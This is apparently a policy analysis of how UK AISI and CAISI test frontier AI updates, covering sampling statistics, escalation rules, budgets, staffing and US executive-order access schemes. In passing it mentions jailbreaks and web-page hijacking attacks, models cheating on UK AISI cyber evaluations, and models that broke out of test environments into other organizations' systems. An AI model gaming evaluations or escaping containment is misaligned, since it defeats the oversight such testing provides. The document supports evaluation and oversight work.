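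The measure misses changes within a type. If the old version gave a vague answer about a pathogen and the new one gives a usable protocol, both count as answers and D does not change. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content as well. Random variation also affects D, because a model may respond differently to the same request each time. A model that refuses a request 90 percent of the time will produce different outcomes in 18 percent of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even without an update. Staff can measure this variation by running the baseline model twice.

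Targeted tests focus on what changed. Suppose a developer adds web search to a model and lets it read much longer documents, without changing its weights. The institute can keep its earlier results on what the model knows without tools. It would test whether hostile web pages can hijack the model, whether searching helps it finish dangerous tasks it previously failed, and whether a jailbreak works better when buried in a long document.

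How much to test depends on the stakes and on how well outsiders can understand the change. A new classifier setting may need a day of attack testing, while a retrained model that comes with only a one-line description may need almost every test repeated.

### When to run a full assessment

The institute and the developer should agree on an escalation rule before the first update, so that neither has to argue about it under deadline pressure. A full assessment could follow if any of these conditions applies:

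- A score in a dangerous area exceeds the baseline model's by more than an agreed limit.
- The repeat tests reveal an important change that the notice does not explain.
- The developer gives users much deeper access, for example by releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning.
- The developer cannot describe the update well enough for staff to choose targeted tests.
- The last full assessment is more than six months old.

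An old jailbreak that starts working again would call for a new test of the safeguards, but not necessarily of the model's capabilities.

The rule also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose staff run 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of being flagged when nothing has changed. An update that changed nothing would still have a 64 percent chance of raising at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). If staff repeat each flagged test and escalate only if the repeat is also flagged, the overall chance of a false alarm drops to about 5 percent.

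### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Two results from UK AISI show how hard it can be to tell from a few attempts whether an update changed anything. One checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 9 successes among 20 attempts, and 62,120 of them split the successes between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, therefore gives a two-sided *p*-value of 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. If the checkpoints were equally capable, more than a third of such comparisons would show a gap at least this large.

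The newer checkpoint would have had to finish at least 9 of its 10 attempts to differ significantly from the older one at the usual 5 percent level. Finishing 8 would have given *p* = 0.07.

The result does not show that the checkpoints were equal, either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference (Newcombe's method) runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 percent, ten attempts per checkpoint would show a significant difference only about 12 percent of the time, so an institute that waited for significance before escalating would usually miss such a doubling.

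The number of attempts each checkpoint needs depends on the difference the institute wants to detect. For true success rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, a common approximation is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent two-sided significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.30 and 0.60, *n* is about 42 attempts per checkpoint. Fisher's test is stricter and would need about 49.

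On long tasks, an institute should record how many steps the model completes, not only whether it finishes, because this gives staff more information from each attempt. As a hypothetical example, if the number of steps varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 8, and the newer checkpoint completes 8 more steps on average, about 17 attempts with each checkpoint would be enough to detect the difference.

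The institute needs to compare the older and newer checkpoints to find out whether the model has become more reliable. If it only wants to know whether a model can complete the simulated attack without help, the older checkpoint's three successes already show that it can.

### Which version to compare with

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the baseline model solves 30 percent of a set of tasks, and the institute does a full assessment if an update raises the score by more than 5 points over the previous version. The developer then releases six updates that each add 4 points. None triggers a full assessment, but the sixth version solves 54 percent of the tasks, 24 points more than the baseline. If the institute had compared each version with the baseline, the second update would have triggered a full assessment with a rise of 8 points.

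The larger difference also takes far fewer attempts to detect. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 30 to 34 percent takes about 2,100 attempts per version, while a rise from 30 to 54 percent takes about 66. An institute that compares only neighboring versions may therefore miss changes because each one is too small to detect.

A 5-point limit is unrealistic for a long agent task because, even if an update changed nothing, ruling out a larger rise would take about 1,000 attempts per version (at a 30 percent success rate, with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power). Limits that tight suit large sets of short, automated questions. For a task like UK AISI's 32-step attack, the institute would have to accept a wider limit and rely more on examining what the model did.

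The institute should therefore apply the escalation limit to the difference from the baseline model. Comparing against the previous version still helps identify which update caused a change. The institute should replace the baseline only after a full assessment, because replacing it whenever an update passed could again let small changes accumulate unnoticed. Staff need continued access to the baseline model to make these comparisons.

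An institute also needs to compare an updated model's safeguards with those of the best version so far. Suppose a jailbreak works 10 percent of the time at baseline, 2 percent after a patch and 9 percent after the next update. The latest version is slightly better than the baseline, but it has lost most of the benefit of the patch.

### What triggers a new assessment today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* list what triggers the companies' own assessments, but none of these triggers by itself gives a government institute a right to test the new version of a model. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how OpenAI applies the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

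| Document | Event that triggers a new assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Within 30 days of such a finding about an internal model, plus a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Before deployment, with periodic deeper tests |
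| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | The first external release, then later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Until the model's retirement |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks | When such grounds arise, plus a check every six months for the most capable models |

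Most of these triggers are circular, because someone has to test a model to know that it has become much more capable. The *Preparedness Framework*, for example, covers small updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI partly addresses this with automated "scalable evaluations", which measure a proxy for a dangerous capability and have preset warning scores. It checks those results with more expensive "deep dives", such as red-teaming by experts. Under its EU framework, OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, but it does not commit to doing so every time.

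Google DeepMind seems to have addressed the same problem in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new "material capability change assessments" that help the company decide whether a version has gained meaningful new abilities. The company can then use a short assessment to decide whether a longer one is necessary, much as an institute would use the repeat tests.

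Developers' rules differ on which baseline to compare an updated model with. Under its EU framework, OpenAI asks whether a model's capabilities have materially changed since the last update to its Model Report, which records its risk assessment. This baseline stays fixed between report updates, so the comparison should catch small gains that add up. Anthropic compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has publicly analyzed, including in system cards. If every small update comes with its own short analysis, the baseline rises each time, and small gains could add up unnoticed. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every publicly deployed model.

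OpenAI's six-monthly check also has exceptions. The company will consider an update to the Model Report unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code. A company that releases models very often might use the one-month exception repeatedly, even though an older model could remain in use after its successor arrives.

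Changes to safeguards get less attention than changes to capability. Anthropic plans to report noteworthy changes to its protections, but generally in the next Risk Report, which may be months away. OpenAI's framework covers deployment changes, such as releasing a model's weights, that make an existing safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable". A weaker classifier setting might not meet that standard. An institute that wants to test safeguards after each change therefore needs its own notice requirement.

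### How often companies promise to test

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers, most of which had not committed to a regular testing schedule. Seven scored 10 percent or less on evaluation frequency. Anthropic received full marks for setting both a time interval and a trigger based on computing power. The South Korean company Naver scored 90 percent for promising evaluations every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

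These scores measure published commitments rather than what companies do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues also found that seven companies said little or nothing about how fine-tuning, better scaffolding and similar improvements after training affect their assessments. Microsoft, one of the exceptions, committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months to measure such gains.

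More frequent testing can make each test worse. Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that the company finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The company said the delay had given its teams time to bring out more of the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

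OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### If the developer's notice is incomplete

An institute that tests only the reported changes will miss anything the developer leaves out. The developer may not know about a flaw, as with the configuration flaws that UK AISI found at OpenAI. It may also label an update minor to avoid delaying a release.

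The repeat tests offer some protection, but only in the areas they cover. The institute could also fully assess a random sample of the updates that a developer calls minor. If it picked one in five, and a developer mislabeled four important updates in a year, the institute would have a 59 percent chance of selecting at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁴). This would give developers a reason to label updates carefully, while most minor updates would still go through quickly.

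### If a small change has a large effect

The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Better scaffolding alone noticeably improved one model's results in UK AISI's cyber testing. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

A small change can also make an old weakness more serious. A new tool might pass all its own tests and still give an attacker a way to exploit a flaw that has been in the product for months, much as hijacking did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Testing the complete product would be more likely to reveal this than testing the tool alone, but staff would still have to think of testing the tool and the flaw together.

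There seems to be little published data on how often minor updates have major effects. An institute could collect it by comparing the results of each full assessment with what the shorter reassessments had led it to expect. If the results were often unexpected, the institute would know that its limits were too loose or that its repeat tests covered the wrong things.

### If the old tests stop measuring the risk

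A fixed set of tests becomes less informative over time. Once a model solves 95 percent of the tasks, the next version can score at most 5 points higher, however much more capable it is. The developer may also improve its safeguards against the specific attacks in the set, as OpenAI could with the UK AISI jailbreaks it used to test its monitors. A good result on those attacks is then little evidence that the safeguards would stop new ones.

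*RADE* therefore combines the fixed set with a fresh set for each update. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests rotating the questions that testers keep secret. Staff can use the fixed questions to compare versions and the fresh ones to check whether the results hold on unfamiliar material. If a model improves only on the fixed set, staff should suspect that the developer has tuned it to those questions, perhaps unintentionally.

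New attacks are worth trying even when the model hasn't changed, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed. The baseline capability result may also have been too low, and OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as a lower bound. Testers who have learned a better technique since the last full assessment should therefore try it on the baseline model too.

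## How many releases can the institutes cover?

The institutes can probably fully test the few models each year that clearly advance the frontier. They can't test every release that thoroughly and also keep permanent teams working with several companies. UK AISI has tested roughly one model a month since it opened in late 2023, while OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five between them in September 2026 alone. CAISI has much less money than UK AISI and no permanent director.

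### Money and staff

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK AISI's parent department at the time, planned to give the institute £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year and then £60 million a year until 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the money is meant "to maintain current operations", so the plan did not allow for a growing number of releases.

In the October 2026 budget, the British chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the same sum, but neither article says how many years it covers. Spread evenly over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The budget also included £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will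 investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit might take some work off UK AISI, but it will probably try to hire the same kind of people.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By its estimate, UK AISI has almost six times as much. The two ratios are consistent. At $1.33 to the pound, a UK AISI budget of £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's regular budget, and a budget of £66 million is about $88 million, or nearly six times CAISI's total with the loan.

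Some members of Congress want to give CAISI more money. A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million for CAISI, but its sponsors had not introduced it when Transformer wrote about it in the summer. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had wanted more, but a procedural rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

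UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Many of them do work other than testing new models. AISI lists research on how to control misaligned systems, how AI might influence people's views, and how to make society more resilient. CAISI has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, according to Transformer. If the same ratio holds for technical staff, CAISI has about 30. If each costs $250,000 a year with overheads, they would use $7.5 million of its regular $10 million budget, leaving little for computing or outside help.

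DSIT's report also says that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The count shows little about how thorough the tests were, since UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and spent months on OpenAI's safeguards. But it suggests that the institute could not fully test every new version from every major developer.

### Turnover at CAISI

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* counts Fall as the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISI still had no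 permanent leader in November. The Associated Press mentions staff departures but gives no number.

The leadership changes do not seem to have stopped the testing. Two of Transformer's sources said CAISI was continuing its tests and research as before, and Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. But a director who leaves after three months has little time to negotiate lasting access with several companies.

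UK AISI has also had an interim director. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took the post in September 2025.

### The releases of September 2026

UK AISI tested one of the five September models, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. The public record says much less about CAISI.

| Model | Developer | UK AISI before release | CAISI before release |
|---|---|---|---|
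| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested | CAISI has published no report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Not tested, because it had no access | CAISI has published no report |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly no access | US officials reportedly wanted to review it; CAISI has published no report |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Reportedly no access | US officials reportedly wanted to review it; CAISI has published no report |
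| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly no access | US officials reportedly wanted to review it; CAISI has published no report |

The entries for the last three models rely on a Politico story that Kelly (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. According to the story, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep the models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly before publication. The request suggests that a US review was planned, but it does not indicate that CAISI carried out the review or that anyone finished it before the models came out on September 22.

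In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments, so the lack of CAISI reports doesn't show how many of the five models it tested, if any. The evidence about UK AISI is better because news reports say directly whether it had access.

Developers' own documents do not settle the question either. Transformer notes that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Yet CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's technology shortly before the US government forced the company to take those models offline. CAISI may have found nothing, reported its findings privately, or started after Anthropic had finished the card.

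It has also become harder to check which companies have agreed to testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

The institutes could clear up much of this without revealing any findings. They would only have to publish the name of each model they tested, the dates of the test, and whether it took place before release.

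### How often the frontier moves

The institutes need to run fewer full tests than there are releases, because many new models are no more capable than the best existing one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model on its capabilities index kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. If every lead lasted that long, the leading model would change about seven times a year.

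A full four-week test would therefore usually finish while the model was still in the lead, if the institute started at release or earlier. If the test had to wait a month for available staff, a more capable model might already be out when the results arrived.

### An illustrative year of testing

A simple example shows how an institute might divide its time. The numbers are hypothetical and describe neither CAISI nor UK AISI.

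Suppose an institute has 15 testers who each work 46 weeks a year, or 690 tester-weeks in total. A full test takes six people four weeks, or 24 tester-weeks, so the institute can run 28 full tests a year with 18 tester-weeks left over. Alternatively, it can form five permanent teams of three, each working with one developer all year. These teams would use all 690 tester-weeks, leaving no time for full tests.

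Difference checks make a compromise possible. Suppose a team of three can check an update against the baseline model in two weeks, using 6 tester-weeks, a quarter of what a full test takes. Each permanent team could then run two full tests and eight checks a year for its developer. A full test would take the team eight weeks, so the scheduled work would fill 32 weeks and leave 14 for open-ended attacks on the developer's safeguards.

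| Plan | Full tests | Two-week checks | Tester-weeks left for open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests only | 28 | 0 | 18 |
| Five permanent teams, no scheduled tests | 0 | 0 | 690 |
| Five permanent teams with scheduled tests | 10 | 40 | 210 |

The third plan covers 50 versions from five developers. Fully testing all 50 would take 1,200 tester-weeks, which would require 27 people.

The plan has less spare time than it appears to, because checks can lead to full tests. If one in five does, the 40 checks add eight full tests, which take another 192 tester-weeks and leave only 18 for open-ended work. Checking each update first still takes less time on average than fully testing every update, unless more than three in four checks lead to a full test.

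Releases also tend to arrive together. Three of the September models came out on the same day, and three full tests at once would need 18 people, more than the whole institute has. Even if companies did not react to each other's launches and 25 releases a year were spread at random, about 30 percent of four-week periods would contain three or more. Rolling access would help, because testers could start on near-final versions at different times.

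Departures reduce capacity further. Suppose three of the 15 testers leave during the year, each post stays empty for 13 weeks, and each replacement works at half speed for the next 13. The institute would then lose about 58 tester-weeks, enough for more than two full tests. The loss could be worse for a permanent team, where one departure takes away a third of the people who know that developer's system.

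### Testing only the biggest advances

An institute can save a lot of time by reserving full tests for models that mark a jump in capability. In the example, testing only the seven new leading models each year would take 168 tester-weeks, about a quarter of the total. UK AISI may already do something similar, since it describes the models it tests as "leading AI systems". It is unclear from that phrase how the institute chooses between them, or how large an advance must be to warrant a test.

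This approach can miss dangerous models that aren't the most capable. If the leading model can help an amateur make a pathogen, a competing model that catches up three months later may be able to do the same. Its safeguards may also be weaker, since FAR.AI found that the cost of jailbreaking leading models varied widely.

A general index can also hide progress in a single field. A model might rank third overall and still be the best at finding software vulnerabilities. An institute would therefore need to run at least a short test of cyber and biological capabilities on every important release before deciding which releases to examine fully.

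Selecting releases by capability also misses changes to safeguards between releases. The institute could set aside separate time to test these changes, with more time for developers whose defenses have failed before.

### Automated tests and outside companies

Automated question sets can cover many more models than human red-teamers can. A recent example is DualChem, the first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing tools for AI systems. The partners announced a joint research agreement in February 2025, and the benchmark appeared in autumn 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

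DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses, in areas such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Unlike the questions in earlier benchmarks, they are not openly harmful requests, and Scale kept them private.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark, roughly as many as UK AISI had tested in its history. The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. Their willingness to answer did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit, although the researchers had expected it to.

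These results are useful for comparing models, but they cover only part of what the institutes test. A fixed set of questions would not have found the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent or the universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's classifiers. It also can't show whether a model will carry out a dangerous task over many steps.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could build similar tests "over and over again" for other fields, while the government would analyze the results and make policy decisions. The first test took more than a year and a half from the announcement of the partnership. Later tests may take less time now that the partners have a working process, but an institute could not count on getting a new benchmark in time for a particular release.

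Hiring outside companies can create conflicts of interest. Scale builds testing tools for private customers as well as governments, so an institute would need to know whether a contractor also works for the developers whose models the institute is testing. Some tests depend on classified information about weapons or cyberattacks, which a contractor's staff may not be allowed to see. Contractors are therefore better suited to building question sets and software than to running the most sensitive tests.

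Automation also shifts some of the cost from staff to computing. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that cheaper tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). If an institute tests twice as many models on a fixed computing budget, it has half as much to spend on each and may underestimate all of them.

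People still have to check the results. UK AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score can be too high as well as too low. Staff who read only the final scores could easily miss the cheating.

### Sharing work between institutes

CAISI and UK AISI could cover more models by dividing the work. They already have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer, and they ran joint tests in 2024. One institute could test a model's cyber capabilities while the other tested its biological safeguards, or each could take the lead with certain developers.

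Dividing the work could leave more flaws undiscovered, because two teams that attack the same system may find different ones. Suppose each team has a 60 percent chance of finding a particular jailbreak, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one team finds it is 84 percent (1 − 0.4²) if both test the model, but 60 percent if only one does. The institutes might therefore split routine capability tests between them but both attack the safeguards of the most dangerous models.

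An equal split would also be unrealistic because CAISI has far fewer people than UK AISI. Each institute could rely on the other only if both were willing and able to share their results. CAISI's results may include classified information, and the reported US request in September shows that UK AISI can lose early access to several models at once. If UK AISI had left those models to CAISI, it would have depended on findings that CAISI might not have been free to share.

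### What testing costs the developers

Developers also need staff for this work. In their accounts of the 2025 collaborations, OpenAI and Anthropic did not say how much staff time the work took, so only a rough illustration is possible.

If a developer assigns two engineers to work half-time with one institute, it gives up the equivalent of one full-time engineer. If four countries' institutes each wanted the same arrangement, it would give up four. A company the size of OpenAI could probably spare them easily, but a startup with 40 engineers would lose a tenth of its technical staff.

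Standing access changes when developers do the work of supporting tests. A one-off test takes up engineers' time just before a release, when they are likely to be busiest. A permanent interface takes more work to build, but the developer can reuse it for later versions. Standing access therefore suits companies that release models often better than those that release one a year. Smaller developers might do better with a shared interface and one set of technical requirements for all the institutes.

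Responding to the findings may take developers more time than supporting the tests. For each report, their staff have to reproduce the problem, find its cause and check that a fix does not block legitimate users. If institutes tested twice as many versions, developers could receive more reports than they could handle promptly. Ranking the reports by severity and grouping those with a common cause would help developers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

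## Who grants government access, and who can end it?

In the United States and the United Kingdom, AI developers decide whether to give government testers access, and they can withdraw it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can legally compel a company to share a model. The US government can also interrupt British access, as it did in autumn 2026 by asking American companies to hold back new models. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

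### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before a model becomes public, assessments after deployment, and joint research. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Experts from across government may take part, and they regularly give CAISI feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

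CAISI's access often appears to be deep. According to the statement, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the unreleased models or say how long the testers had them.

NIST added that the new agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. So a change of administration was enough to reopen terms less than two years old. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

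These agreements are the closest American arrangements to standing access because they cover the period after release as well as before it. But NIST's statement does not specify how long they last, which updates they cover, or how much notice either side must give to end them. CAISI drafted them to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. This flexibility could help its staff add a new kind of test quickly, but it could also let a developer narrow its cooperation without breaking the agreement.

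It has since become less clear who directs the work on the American side. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route to government access on June 2, 2026, with an executive order that the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists as number 14409. The order concerns models that could be unusually useful for hacking. It gave several departments 60 days to design the scheme, which works in four steps, according to the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*:

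1. Government agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
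4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order also rules out any reading that would authorize a mandatory license, permit or clearance for releasing a model. Even if the NSA found a model alarming, the order would not give it the power to stop the release.

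The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work under this part of the order, and they consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. A draft from May did not include this consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. This part of the order does not mention CAISI, which may still do some of the testing, but the order does not guarantee it a role.

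The access resembles the one-off tests of 2024 more than the collaborations of 2025. It is triggered by a planned release and ends when the release happens. The order does not provide for retesting after an update, trying new jailbreaks on a public model, or examining safeguards between releases. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it also had strong cyber capabilities.

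A full 30-day window would contain 20 to 22 working days, just meeting the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. It would be several times longer than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. It is also unclear whether the window includes the time the NSA needs to measure a model and decide whether it is covered.

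### How 90 days became 30

The draft that Trump had been expected to sign on May 21 allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR. These periods equal about 64 and 10 working days, so the final figure was much closer to what those officials wanted.

LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, relays Politico's reporting that Trump "abruptly rejected" the draft after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who favored fewer restrictions. Politico also reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Claude Mythos, because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look. The final order largely follows their approach.

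The administration says it is keeping the scheme voluntary to avoid stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet accompanying the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Anthropic called the order "an important step", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right".

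Developers had a commercial reason to resist a 90-day wait. By Epoch AI's estimate, a leading model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. Ninety days is almost 13 weeks, so a company that waited while its competitors did not would often release a model that was already behind. Even 30 days is about 60 percent of the median lead. The delay would be shorter if the government's test overlapped with the company's own final checks. If every leading developer waited equally long, none would fall behind the others, but in a voluntary scheme each company has to consider that a competitor may not wait.

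### The unpublished framework

In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that by August 3 the administration had finished the detailed framework the order called for, but gave no details. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites an official who said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps. The White House presented the framework to technology companies the next day.

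The administration had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version seems to have appeared since. What outsiders know comes mostly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet, relays what three people told Axios:

- The framework covers closed models and exempts open ones.
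- The government tests each model in a secure environment, using a classified process.
- During the 30-day review, the developer's own employees have only limited use of the model.

The claim about a limit on employees is third-hand, and the order itself contains no such limit. It would be a significant addition because, unlike an ordinary pre-release test, it would restrict a company's internal use of a model while the government looked for problems. It would also make participation more burdensome, since the company's engineers would have to work without its best model for up to a month.

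The exemption for open models is better supported, since *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it after the August meeting. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that a developer cannot recall. The government can still test an open model after release, but by then attackers have it too.

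Secrecy may also favor large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The administration had previewed it to the large companies but largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can plan its release around them, but a smaller competitor might learn late in development that the government expects to review its model. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that argument does not apply to deadlines, eligibility or confidentiality rules.

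The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The article also asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

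### How voluntary is a voluntary review?

The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to participate. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, that these companies may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. They advise developers to expect significant government interest and to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

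Export law also gives the government a much stronger power over releases. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article based on Financial Times reporting, says the authorities acted after finding a jailbreak. The restrictions barred all foreign nationals from access to the models, including employees of American AI companies, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks.

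CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's technology shortly before this happened, though it is not publicly known whether its staff found the jailbreak. If they did, Anthropic had agreed to a test that contributed to an order it could not refuse. Other developers might then hesitate to give testers a helpful-only model or to explain how their safeguards work. Or they might cooperate more, hoping that early testing would let them fix a flaw before the government reacted.

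Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave the company's view in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wrote that the government was already testing models before the framework was complete, and asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach" so that trusted defenders could get new models quickly. Developers may therefore want firm rules for their own reasons, since an unpredictable review can be worse for them than a long one.

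### Interruptions in 2026

Anthropic was the first to interrupt access. It halted outside cyber evaluations of its models from July 23 and later resumed them. A week into the halt, the company disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. Stopping risky tests while engineers make the environment safe is sensible, but a long halt prevents outsiders from checking new versions. A standing agreement could address this by letting government testers continue on isolated computers, or by setting a date for both sides to review the halt.

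On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The model has relaxed safeguards, and similar American organizations got access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

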